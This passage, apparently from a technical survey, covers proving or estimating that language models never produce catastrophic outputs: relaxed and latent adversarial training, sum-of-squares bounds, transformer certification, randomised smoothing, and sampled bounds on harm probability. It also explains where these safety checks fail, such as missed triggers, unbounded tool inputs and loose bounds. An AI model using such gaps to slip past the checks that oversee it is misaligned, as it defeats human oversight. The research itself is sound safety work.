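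This is a sum-of-squares proof. It has to hold against an adversary that only states an average for each input and each product of two inputs, such that no square of a linear expression has a negative average. These averages form a pseudodistribution, and they needn't come from actual values for the inputs or even a probability distribution over them. In the three-input case, the adversary can state an average of 0 for each input and −½ for each product of two different inputs. These averages meet the condition on squares and give a score of 1.5. No real distribution has them, because no setting of the three inputs scores above 1.

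A stronger proof system takes attacks away from the adversary. If it may also square quadratic expressions, it can use

(1 + s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃)² = 4 + 4(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃) ≥ 0,

which gives the exact bound of 1. Such proofs contain many more terms when there are many inputs. The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues apply to ReLU networks is a simple version of the same method. Its bound of 2.41 for the two-ReLU network comes from averages that no distribution over inputs could have.

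Christiano gave two other examples. In first-order logic, the adversary must find a mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. This differs from finding a real attack only for infinite structures, where the axioms may permit extra objects, such as whole numbers larger than every ordinary one. In certain linear programming proofs, the adversary attacks an extrapolation of the network. The triangle relaxation is like this because it lets a ReLU return 1.5 when given 1.

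### Doing without a formal specification

Christiano then reversed the argument. If a proof system amounts to an adversary with extra attacks, researchers could begin with the adversary and skip the formal specification. They would take some external way to recognise catastrophes, such as a careful overseer, and extend it to judge the extra attacks too. They would then build an adversary to search for an attack that this extended checker classifies as catastrophic.

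Coverage also matters in AI alignment, where Christiano wanted an adversary with some control over a model's internal computation to be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally.

Extending the checker is the hard part. It is easy in the three-input example, because the score is a formula and each product can be replaced with its claimed average. An overseer's judgement isn't a formula, and it is unclear what a person should conclude from a list of averages that no input has. A pseudo-input is easier to judge, but the verdict is still a prediction about inputs the overseer hasn't seen. A proof would require the extended checker to be at least as strict as the original on every real input, and sampling alone could not confirm this.

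Christiano acknowledged that the dual would no longer be a traditional certificate. It would have a "subtle statistical interpretation", which he did not explain.

One possible interpretation comes from sampling. Suppose the adversary draws its attacks independently from a fixed distribution, and an overseer with the extended checker finds no catastrophe in 300,000 of them. One can then be 95% confident that fewer than one such attack in 100,000 is catastrophic. Applying this result to deployment requires knowing how often the adversary produces failures compared with ordinary use. If it produces them at least 1,000 times as often, the failure rate in deployment is below one in 100 million, which still allows an average of up to ten catastrophes per billion uses. If the adversary can't represent some trigger, the test provides no assurance about that trigger.

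*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure instead of searching for one. ARC expects its methods to be instances of relaxed adversarial training. They would model how activations are distributed for a given distribution of inputs and calculate the probability that a catastrophe detector fires. In one illustration, the detector fires only if 20 features are active at once, each with a probability of 1/100. Treating the features as independent gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰, but if a single earlier activation controls all 20, the true probability is 1/100. Such an estimate can therefore be far too low, and training a model to lower it might make the problem worse by favouring failures that the estimate misses.

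Unreachable activations also cause more trouble for an estimate than for a proof. Suppose a network calculates the same yes-or-no answer twice and does something catastrophic if the two results differ. They never differ on a real input, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin flips would put the risk at one half. ARC warns that probability placed on inconsistent activations can leave an estimate "arbitrarily disconnected" from how the network works. Allowing only activations that inputs can produce removes this problem. But the estimate can then be above zero only if a catastrophic input exists, and deciding whether one exists is the original hard search.

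ARC suggests tracking summary quantities such as averages, even if they turn out to be inconsistent in some way nobody has noticed, and gives sum of squares as an example. The guarantee then depends on which pseudodistribution one chooses. Choosing the one with the highest score gives a sound but possibly very loose upper bound, while choosing the most plausible one gives a best guess. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC pursues best guesses built from heuristic assumptions and acknowledges that they can perform terribly when those assumptions fail. It hopes each failure will reveal structure in the network that can be used to improve the estimate.

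### Turning a latent adversary into a certificate

To get a proof from an attack on activations, one would have to repair each missing condition:

1. Define the input region, and write the harm score as a calculation on the network's output.
2. Choose a layer and compute a set that contains all the activations that inputs in the region can produce there.
3. Replace PGD with bound propagation through the remaining layers and the harm score.
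4. If the bound is above the threshold, look for a real violation, tighten the set, split it into cases, or train the network to lower the bound.

The set needs to cover the reachable activations at only one layer if everything the later layers use passes through that layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) often attacks several layers at once, but once the set covers the first of these, attacking the others only loosens the bound. For a language model, the set must cover all token positions together, including those in the reply, because the earlier layers' activations at the reply positions also depend on the prompt.

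Whether the search yields a proof also depends on the shape of the set. In the two-ReLU network with a threshold of 2.5, searching the diamond of reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) proves the property, but the smallest ball and the smallest box around the diamond both contain false alarms.

The conversion is simple for TAPS because its box already covers the reachable activations. Replacing PGD with IBP for the remaining layers makes the bound sound, but the result is ordinary IBP, with the overestimate that TAPS was designed to avoid.

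A loose relaxation also causes problems in training. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* reports that when the relaxation is loose, highly damaging activations are easy to find and lie far from its boundary. Removing only the areas near the boundary would not exclude them.

Choosing a layer near the input makes the reachable set easier to describe, but the bounds then have to pass through almost the whole network. Fewer layers remain if the chosen layer is near the output, but covering the activations of every prompt is much harder there.

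### A limit that holds for every prompt

Layer normalisation, a step in most language models, makes it easy to cover every prompt. It takes the d numbers that represent a token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting numbers z₁, …, z_d sum to 0, and their squares sum to d. The network then multiplies each zₖ by a learned scale γₖ and adds a learned offset βₖ, giving yₖ = γₖzₖ + βₖ.

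These two facts limit every coordinate, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. Pick one coordinate zₖ. The other d − 1 coordinates must add up to −zₖ, and their squares must add up to d − zₖ². For a given sum, the squares add up to the least when all the numbers are equal, and in that case they add up to zₖ²/(d − 1). Therefore

zₖ²/(d − 1) ≤ d − zₖ²,

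which simplifies to zₖ² ≤ d − 1. Each output yₖ is thus within |γₖ|√(d − 1) of its offset βₖ. For d = 4,096, that is about 64|γₖ|.

No prompt of any length can exceed this limit, whatever the earlier layers do. Software adds a tiny constant to the variance before dividing, which only makes the outputs smaller. Many recent models use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, and its limit is |γₖ|√d, or exactly 64|γₖ|.

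This covers all possible text with almost no computation, but the set is enormous. The root mean square of the zₖ is 1, so the limit is about 64 times a typical value. One coordinate can reach the limit only if all the others are tiny, but the box of limits allows all 4,096 to reach it together, which would make the sum of their squares 4,095 times too large. Suppose every γₖ is 1 and a neuron in the next layer gives each coordinate a weight of 1/64 or −1/64. Its input would usually be around 1 and could never exceed 64, but the box allows nearly 4,096.

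Replacing the box with the exact set of normalised vectors would tighten the bound, but probably not enough. Suppose the specification is that a certain token must never get the highest score. At the last normalisation, just before the model scores each token, the exact set contains a vector that points in the direction of that token's own weights. For most choices of forbidden token, this vector would probably give that token the highest score, even if no prompt could produce the vector. In that case, a verifier would report a false alarm however tightly it bounded the set.

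If the search starts at an earlier layer, the later layers could still prevent the failure, but the verifier has to pass its bound through more layers, which loosens it. In most current language models, part of the signal also bypasses each earlier normalisation, so a verifier would have to bound that part too. It could add up the largest possible contribution from each earlier block, but that would make the set of activations larger still.

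Zhang and colleagues tested the normalisation limit on a small two-layer transformer. With neither this limit nor a similar constraint on attention, the average width of the output bounds grew from 1.1 to 4,481 as the allowed change to the input increased from 0.01 to 0.1. With the normalisation limit alone, the width was 7.3 at a change of 0.02 and 8.3 at 0.1. The limit stopped the bounds from growing so wide, but over that range they hardly depended on the input region. A bound like this applies to almost any input, so it can establish a property of a particular prompt only if that property holds nearly everywhere.

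The limit of 64 can't be compared directly with the radius of 6 that Assogba and colleagues used for LAT. The limit applies to each coordinate after normalisation, while the radius limits the total length of a change to the residual stream or the token embeddings before normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation can shrink or magnify that change. If a token's 4,096 numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, their vector has length 640, and a change of length 6 can turn it by only about half a degree. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the vector has length 6.4, and the same change can turn it by about 70 degrees. Finding out how much of the normalised set a LAT attack covers would require measuring the activations at the layer it attacks.

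### What each method gives up

The table compares an attack on real inputs with the main methods that use an enlarged set. The entries for convex relaxation and certified training assume the verifier is correct.

| | PGD on real inputs | Convex relaxation | Certified training, then verification | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | Possible | None in the input region | None in regions with a certificate | Possible, inside and outside the ball |
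| False alarms | None | Common on ordinary networks | Fewer | Possible, and training may respond to them |
| Lost ability | None, if only used for testing | None, as the network stays the same | Often a large loss of accuracy | Ranges from slight to severe |
| Compute | Many runs of the network per input | From about two runs for IBP to exponential time with case splitting | Extra work in training, then a verifier run per region | Several search steps per training example |
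| Scale | Large models, if gradients are available | Large image networks for small regions, but only small transformers in the competition | Mostly small image classifiers | Language models with billions of parameters |
| Specification | A score to raise and a set of allowed inputs | An exact input region and a computable harm score | The same, with a score suitable for training | Examples of good behaviour, plus bad examples if targeted |
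| What one can say if no violation turns up | "This search found no failing input" | "No input in this region violates the specification", if the bound is below the threshold | The same, for each region with a certificate | "This search found no bad output near these activations" |

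## Applying sound bounds to language models

Language models are transformers, so a bound on a harm score has to account for attention, softmax and normalisation as well as linear layers. Researchers have proved properties of single parts of a model with over a hundred million parameters. Most of those proofs cover only tiny changes to a given text, which is far less than a claim about everything a model might write has to cover.

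### Products of uncertain numbers

Attention heads move information between tokens. To compute one head's output at a given position, a text-generating model takes these steps:

1. Compute a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one.
2. Give each token a score, which is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the key's length.
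3. Apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weight of token j is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens.
4. Average the value vectors using these weights.

The first step is linear, so a verifier can treat it exactly. The dot product is harder because the query and the key both depend on the input. Suppose each is a single number, q = 1 + u and k = 1 − u, where u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − u², so the true maximum is 1. IBP uses only the ranges of q and k, which are both [0.5, 1.5], and gives an upper bound of 1.5² = 2.25.

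A linear bound does better. Neither 1.5 − q nor k − 0.5 can be negative, so their product can't be either, which rearranges to

qk ≤ 1.5k + 0.5q − 0.75 = 1.25 − u.

This is at most 1.75. Swapping q and k gives a limit of 1.25 + u, and the average of the two limits is 1.25. As with the slopes for a ReLU, any weighted average of the two limits is sound, but poorly chosen weights give a looser bound.

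An excess of 0.25 in each product can add up to a large error in the score. Each query and key in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, has 64 entries. If all 64 products are 0.25 too high, the score is 64 × 0.25/8 = 2 too high, and softmax turns that into a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Bounds are far tighter on much smaller input regions. If u lies between −r and r, the excess is 2r + r² for IBP and r² for the averaged linear bound. At r = 0.05, these are 0.1025 and 0.0025. Tight bounds on a tiny region are therefore little evidence of how the same method would perform on a larger one.

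*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that this product makes attention hard to certify. If the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is intractable. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently, even with softmax included.

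Ataei's own relaxation gives each product its own variable in a positive semidefinite matrix, like the semidefinite relaxation for ReLUs. It bounds the exponential from below by the function itself and from above by a straight line. The error shrinks at least as fast as r², and a computer can calculate a limit on it in advance. Someone who gets a loose certificate can then judge whether the relaxation or the model is responsible for the looseness.

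### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax loosens bounds when a verifier treats the weights as independent. For example, suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between 0 and log 2. Each score's exponential then lies between 1 and 2, so each weight lies between 1/5 and 1/2. Bounding the weights separately gives an output of at most ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. Requiring them to sum to 1 lowers this bound to 1.3.

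The true maximum for these score ranges is 1.25, which occurs when only the token with value 2 has its highest score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this maximum without trying every combination. Raising one score while holding the others fixed moves the output in only one direction, so some optimum has every score at an end of its range. After the tokens are sorted by value, the maximum is the largest output found by giving the top m tokens their highest scores and the rest their lowest, for each possible m. In the example, the four candidates are 1, 1.25, 1.2 and 1. K tokens give K + 1 candidates, compared with 2ᴷ combinations.

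They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the values and score ranges alone. A tighter bound has to use relationships between the scores. For instance, if all three scores always rise and fall by the same amount, the weights never change and the output is always 1.

The exact softmax bound helped a lot on small image classifiers that treat patches as tokens. On a model that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 77.8%. The new method took less than a tenth of a second per problem in representative small tests, while branch and bound took over four minutes. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, the share certified rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

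The method certified fewer synthetic problems as sequences grew longer, from 18% with four tokens to none with 32 or more. Most of this decline came from smaller margins in the problems themselves. The average margin under the best attack fell from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the average gap between the attack and the bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

Normalisation divides one uncertain number by another. Suppose a token has two activations, t and −t, with t between 1 and 3. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is t, so the normalised activations are always 1 and −1. A verifier that bounds t and the standard deviation separately, then divides, gets a range of 1/3 to 3 for the first activation. The √(d − 1) limit on normalised activations would lower the upper bound from 3 to 1 here, but it is much looser for a token with thousands of activations.

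A developer can also remove the operation. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed layer normalisation from a trained GPT-2-sized model that already used simpler substitutes for softmax and the usual activation function. The model's loss rose by only 0.0087.

### Errors that add up over depth

Good relaxations of each operation can still give a poor bound on the whole network. Suppose one head's output contains the term u² and another's contains −u², where u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The terms cancel when the model adds the outputs, but bounding them separately allows up to 0.01 from the first head and 0 from the second, so the upper bound on their sum is 0.01 instead of 0. Ataei proves that any relaxation that handles one operation at a time adds up the largest values of such terms, whatever slopes it uses. This total can exceed the true maximum because the terms may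 not reach their largest values together. In GPT-2's blocks, the looseness of CROWN's bounds closely followed the predicted excess.

A verifier can track how errors depend on one another by using a richer set such as a zonotope, which is a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of these factors, so it can represent the product of a query and a key exactly. However, multiplying two sets with 100 terms each gives up to 10,000 terms, and multiplying two sets of that size gives up to 100 million.

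Zhang and colleagues, whose work on certified interpretability supplied the normalisation limit, avoid this growth by approximating all the layers together with one linear function at the original input. An error term covers the difference between this function and the layers' actual output. The set stays small however deep the network is, but the result is a proof only if the error term is provably large enough.

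### How far certification has come

In 2020, Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to the attention layers of transformers. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes to certify perturbations that were on average 28 times larger than those earlier methods could certify. They also proved that a classifier's answer stayed the same when any of the words in a long text could be replaced with a synonym. Checking every combination of synonyms individually would have taken hundreds of times longer.

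The 2026 work covers larger models but usually proves less about them. Ataei certified all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time, by bounding one linear function of each head's output under small changes to its normalised input tokens. The new bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN. They were not propagated through the rest of the model, so they do not limit the text it generates.

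Zhang and colleagues certified statements about where an attention head attends. They used 60 sentences that repeat a name and asked whether a head in GPT-2 small's first layer would keep attending most to the same token if every number in the embeddings changed slightly. Earlier interpretability research had found that two of these heads had the same role, spotting the repeated name. At a change of 0.0005, one head passed in all 60 sentences and the other in only one, and at 0.002 both failed.

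They estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the region contains no text except the original sentence. If one only cares about real text, running the model once on that sentence is enough. The certificate can still help someone decide which heads matter, which is why Zhang and colleagues wanted it.

They also tried a region that does contain other text, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a classifier with 4.4 million parameters. Depending on the set of paraphrases, one head passed in 43–57% of cases and the other in 0–57%. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach with GPT-2, using zonotopes to verify its components inside regions built from word replacements.

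For deeper layers and whole models, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error term by sampling and then multiply it by 1.5 or 2 for safety. A sampled maximum may be less than half the true one, so calling all their certificates sound, as they do, is too strong. They also give a formula for a proven error term, which on a four-layer test model was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is encouraging but is the same kind of evidence that PGD gives.

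Even with the sampled error term, the method certified only 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes, although it contained only 8,192 numbers (eight tokens of 1,024 each).

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with models of up to three billion parameters. The method copies each block of a model into a simpler program, measures how far the copy's output differs from the original's on a set of prompts, and records the result in a file that others can recheck. Andric also proved a theorem in Lean that limits the difference between the original model and the full copy. If block i has an error of at most εᵢ and block j can stretch a difference by at most a factor Lⱼ, the total difference is at most the sum of the errors εᵢ, each multiplied by the factors Lⱼ of all later blocks.

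The theorem is correct, but it requires each εᵢ to hold for all inputs, and Andric measured the errors only on prompts, with just two prompts in one GPT-2 test. The stretching factors, L, affect the bound even more. With 20 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the total is at most 0.2 if every L is 1, but about 10,500 if every L is 2. Andric assumes that the blocks of real models have an L of at most 1 everywhere but cannot show it, and therefore claims no guarantee for all inputs. Even an unconditional version would prove only that the copy behaves like the original, and both could still be unsafe.

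| Work | Largest model | Inputs covered | Property | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small image classifiers | Small changes to every pixel | The answer stays the same | Proof |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, one head at a time | Small changes to the tokens a head reads | A limit on the head's output | Proof |
| Zhang and colleagues, first layer | GPT-2 small | Embedding changes too small to reach another token | The head attends most to the same token | Proof |
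| Zhang and colleagues, deeper layers and whole models | GPT-2 medium | The same | Stable attention or output | Error term estimated from samples |
| Andric | Llama-3.2-3B | The prompts tested | The copy matches the original | Measured errors, with assumed stretching factors for whole models |

The first three rows are proofs about exact real-number arithmetic.

### Beyond a single forward pass

All these results concern one run of a network on an input of fixed length, but a chatbot runs its network again for every token it writes.

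Suppose the verifier's bounds leave five possible next tokens at each step. Following each possibility separately gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, replies of 20 tokens. The verifier can instead put a box around the five embeddings and compute the next bounds from the box. But the box also contains mixtures that don't correspond to any token, which loosens those bounds and leaves more tokens possible. If the model samples its tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary is possible from the first step.

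Changes to a prompt are also hard to describe as a region. A box around each embedding can cover word substitutions, but inserting a word shifts the positions of all later words and changes their activations.

Long contexts make the calculation too large. To bound a layer, backward substitution needs a coefficient linking each activation in that layer to each number in the input. With 1,000 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, that is up to 1.7 × 10¹³ coefficients, or 67 terabytes at four bytes each. A verifier can process them in batches, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that memory was already the practical limit for much smaller networks.

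Some language models avoid attention and keep a fixed-size state that they update at every token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that IBP can cover contexts of any length for these models. In the simplest case, the state is a single number h that becomes 0.9h + u at each token, where u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If h starts between −1 and 1, the new h is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in absolute value, so h never leaves that range, and proving this takes the same amount of computation for any number of tokens.

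In a real model such as Mamba, the factor 0.9 depends on the input, but it can't be negative, so the argument still holds. The argument fails for models whose updates rotate the state. Xie and Alanwar give a two-number example where each update shrinks the state by 15%, but the smallest box containing the rotated box is 20% wider than the previous box. After 100 tokens, the true state is within about five times the size of a single input perturbation, while the box extends to about 200 million times the size of that perturbation.

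The certificates for deep models cover a passage repeated any number of times before a document, with different small changes to each copy. Another version covers every context that uses only tokens from a chosen set. In tests, this version gave useful bounds mainly when the set contained a single token, so unlimited length was much easier to cover than unlimited content.

Tools enlarge the input region again. If a model can search the web, its next input includes whatever the search returns. The verifier must then either model the tool or prove a bound that holds for every possible result. If the tool can return any text, even a proof about a single prompt has to cover all possible text.

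Whether an output is harmful may depend on facts outside the calculation. A command to delete a folder is harmless if there is a backup and disastrous otherwise. No function of the network's output can distinguish these cases. The specification would have to include the state of the computer, or forbid the command in both cases and lose useful behaviour.

### Why reading the weights helps

A verifier that can only send in text and read the output would be unworkable because there are too many possible texts. Agarwal and colleagues claim that such a verifier may need as many queries as there are inputs, and the proof is short. If the verifier declares a model safe after leaving one input untested, there could be a second model that gives the same outputs on every other input but does something forbidden on that one. Every query would get the same answer as before, so the verifier would wrongly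 declare the second model safe too. A sound verifier of this kind must therefore test every input before approving a model.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with well-understood verification methods. But their procedure fills a table with the model's output on every combination of a beginning and an ending. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and at most two tokens in each part, the table has about 10²⁰ entries, so this approach has the same problem. The automaton also only approximates the transformer, so a property of the automaton may not hold for the transformer.

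The argument fails if the verifier can read the weights, because the altered model has different weights even though it answers every query in the same way. Suppose a harm score is a weighted sum of 20 switches, each set to 0 or 1, with fixed weights. To find the exact maximum, a black-box verifier may have to test all 1,048,576 settings, while a verifier that can read the weights only has to add up the positive ones.

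Ataei shows that a similar method works for a real attention head: if each position has a list of allowed tokens, a computer can efficiently find the head's exact worst case. Each token has a value v and a weight w, which is the exponential of its score. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, so it exceeds a threshold λ exactly when the sum of w(v − λ) is positive. For a given query, each position contributes to this sum separately, so the computer can pick the token with the largest w(v − λ) at each position and check whether the total is positive.

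In the first layer, this method could cover all 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. For each of the 100,000 possible final tokens, there are 19 earlier positions with 100,000 options each. That makes about 190 billion pairs to evaluate for each λ, which is practical on modern hardware. The method stops working at the second layer because each token's activations there depend on the tokens before it, so the computer can no longer choose the tokens separately.

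Deciding whether a network can reach a given output is NP-hard even when its weights are known, because networks can encode logic puzzles. Reading the weights is useful when they have structure that a proof can exploit. A presentation from the Topos Institute (2024) describes a trade-off between the computing needed to check a proof and the tightness of its bound. Testing every input gives the exact answer but takes an enormous amount of computing, while a trivial proof takes almost none but guarantees very little. The presentation hypothesizes that understanding how a model works allows tighter bounds for the same amount of computing.

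### Is an easy property easy to prove?

Christiano hoped that a model trained for verification could be proven to satisfy an undemanding property with some margin. This is clearly possible when the property is that the model never outputs a particular token, because blocking that token makes the proof trivial. But whether a reply is judged catastrophic depends on its whole text, so blocking one token is not enough.

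A property can also hold for a random model with room to spare and still be hard to prove. In the random ReLU networks that Raghunathan and colleagues studied, with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 ReLUs, the triangle bound is at least 50 million and the semidefinite bound is a constant times about 2 million. If that constant is 1, a threshold of 10 million is about five times the semidefinite bound, so the property holds, but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it.

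Slack is also of limited use when errors grow with depth. Suppose the true maximum is 10 below the threshold, and the bound's excess doubles at each of 32 layers. The initial excess must then be below about two billionths to keep the bound under the threshold. Making the slack ten times larger allows only about three more layers. Reducing the growth to 10% per layer helps far more, because the initial excess could then be as large as 0.47. So Christiano's hope depends mostly on whether training can keep this growth slow without ruining the model.

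Image classifiers are a poor test of this. Certified training greatly reduces their accuracy, but it requires them to keep giving the correct answer when any picture is changed slightly, which is more demanding than the kind of property Christiano has in mind.

Xie and Alanwar come closer, because they trained small language classifiers on their certificate for repeated contexts. On one task, models using minGRU, a simple recurrent design, kept nearly as many certificates with repeated contexts as without them, and their accuracy stayed above 80% in every run. Mamba models fell below 78% in two of three runs. How much is lost therefore depends on the architecture, and the loss can be modest with a suitable one.

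However, the successful models retained no detectable evidence of an earlier document after 4,096 further tokens, and a model that forgets its context is easy to protect from it. On a separate memory task, the certificates held with little loss of memory only when Xie and Alanwar limited how long the model could remember to twice the span the task needed.

Agarwal and colleagues expect a similar conflict in transformers. Limiting how strongly a network can react to small input changes would tighten its bounds but also prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many tasks require. They argue that training with such limits has so far produced weak certificates and made models noticeably less capable.

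Somani's experiments at GPT-2 scale suggest that building a mechanism to be verified may work better than searching a finished model for one. The task was to match an opening quotation mark or bracket with the right closing one. Somani used short programs to replace the attention heads involved. The version built for quotation marks passed its checks with only three connections between its parts. For brackets, the mechanism extracted from the model gave exact results only when it kept all 144 heads. Somani concludes that verification at this scale requires building the object to be verified.

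These results support a narrow version of Christiano's hope, in which training or construction makes some properties provable in small models or in small parts of larger ones. None of them involves a model that writes text and a judge that decides whether the text is catastrophic. A small test seems possible with a generator of a few million parameters, a fixed judge network, replies of a few tokens, and a prompt template with too many combinations to enumerate. The developer would train the generator to lower a bound on the judge's score, then repeat the experiment with deeper models. Christiano's hope would look much stronger if the bound's excess stayed below the slack as depth increased and the model could still do its job.

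## Weaker guarantees that can reach a large model

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model never helps cause a catastrophe. Someone who has to judge such a model can still establish weaker claims, but each of them leaves something out:

| Method | What one can claim | Inputs covered | What one gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a small filter | The filter gives the right answer | Boxes of sentence embeddings | The large model, and sentences outside the boxes |
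| Randomised smoothing | A vote over noisy copies of the input gives the same answer | All small changes to one input | The original model's own answer |
| Adding up harmful replies | Harm is at least this likely | One prompt | Any evidence of safety |
| Sampling replies | Harm is at most this likely, at a chosen confidence | One prompt, or one distribution of prompts | Very rare harms, and prompts that an attacker picks |
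| Compact proofs | Average accuracy is at least this high | Every input to a tiny model | The worst case |
| Estimating rare outputs | A best guess at a tiny probability | One distribution of inputs | Any guaranteed bound |

### Verifying a filter

A developer can put a small classifier in front of a language model and verify only the classifier. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition, contains two such classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other handles medical queries. Each takes an embedding of 30 numbers from a separate language model, passes it through 128 ReLUs and scores two classes, so it has only 4,226 parameters.

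Each property requires the classifier to give the right class everywhere in one of the boxes described earlier, drawn around a sentence and its altered versions. The two best tools settled all 1,080 properties within the limit of 20 seconds per property. They proved 418 and found violations of the other 662. Some of these violations may be false alarms that occur at points no sentence produces.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of embeddings and actual sentences the "embedding gap". To measure it, they generated new variants of sentences from two datasets, one of chatbot questions and one of medical queries, and counted how many fell inside the regions. Small cubes, extending 0.005 in each direction, are easy to verify but contained only 1.95% of the new questions and 0.09% of the new queries. Boxes built around altered sentences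 contained 47.67% and 28.74%, respectively.

The verifier, Marabou, could prove the property for only 11.69% of these larger boxes on the chatbot task and 61.57% on the medical one. Training the classifiers against PGD attacks inside the boxes raised these shares to 45.12% and 82.24%. If the proved boxes hold a proportionate share of the new sentences, the proofs cover between a fifth and a quarter of them. A program produced those sentences by altering existing ones, so the proofs may cover less of what people write unprompted.

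A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, one output was a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it.

Even a perfect filter would prove nothing about the model behind it. A prompt that the filter correctly allows can still lead to harm.

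### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random Gaussian noise to an input many times and choose the class that the network predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network predicts that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter which class is most likely. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

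Text needs a different kind of noise, such as hiding tokens at random. Suppose a filter hides each token of a prompt with probability 0.9 and takes a majority vote over many such copies. Replacing k tokens changes only the copies in which at least one replaced token stays visible, a share of 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If the filter flags 95% of the copies of a harmful prompt, replacing any five tokens can change its verdict on at most 41% of them. At least 54% are still flagged, so the outcome of the vote stays the same, though it might change with six replacements.

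The certificate covers every possible choice of five replacements, however large the filter is. But it applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and the filter may misclassify a prompt when given only a tenth of the text. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

### Lower bounds on harm

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful replies and add up their probabilities.

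Suppose the search finds two harmful branches. One starts with a token of probability 0.001 and then turns harmful with probability 0.2, so it contributes 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The other contributes 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003. No reply can follow both branches, so their probabilities add. The total probability of harm is therefore at least 0.00023, since any harmful replies the search missed would only increase it.

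Nazeri and colleagues use activations to guide the search. They average the model's activations over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search favours likely branches whose activations point in that direction. Once the judge classifies the beginning of a reply as harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, so the search adds that branch's probability to the bound without exploring it further. The bound is sound even if the direction is badly chosen, because it depends only on the judge's verdicts and the model's probabilities.

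In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge checked only for three chemical names. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, while the guided search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response. For a similar question put to a different model, the bound was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to matter much in practice.

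A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The search returns zero when it finds nothing, and zero is a valid lower bound for every model, including one that always does harm.

### Upper bounds on harm

To limit the probability of harm from above, one can sample replies and apply the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put an interval around an unknown probability. Suppose a judge finds all of 10,000 independent replies harmless. If the true probability of harm is p, a run like this has probability (1 − p)^10,000. The usual 95% interval ends where that figure falls to 2.5%:

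p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00037.

The probability of harm is therefore below about one in 2,700, unless the sample was unusually lucky. A million replies to the same prompt could still include about 370 harmful ones. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 3.7 billion harmless replies. The same formula works for prompts drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but not for prompts an attacker chooses.

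*BEAVER* computes both limits without sampling. At each step, it extends the most probable unfinished reply and updates the total probabilities of acceptable, harmful and unresolved replies. If acceptable replies in the example account for 0.90 of the probability, the chance of harm is between 0.00023 and 0.10. *BEAVER* also proves that no other search order resolves all replies above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

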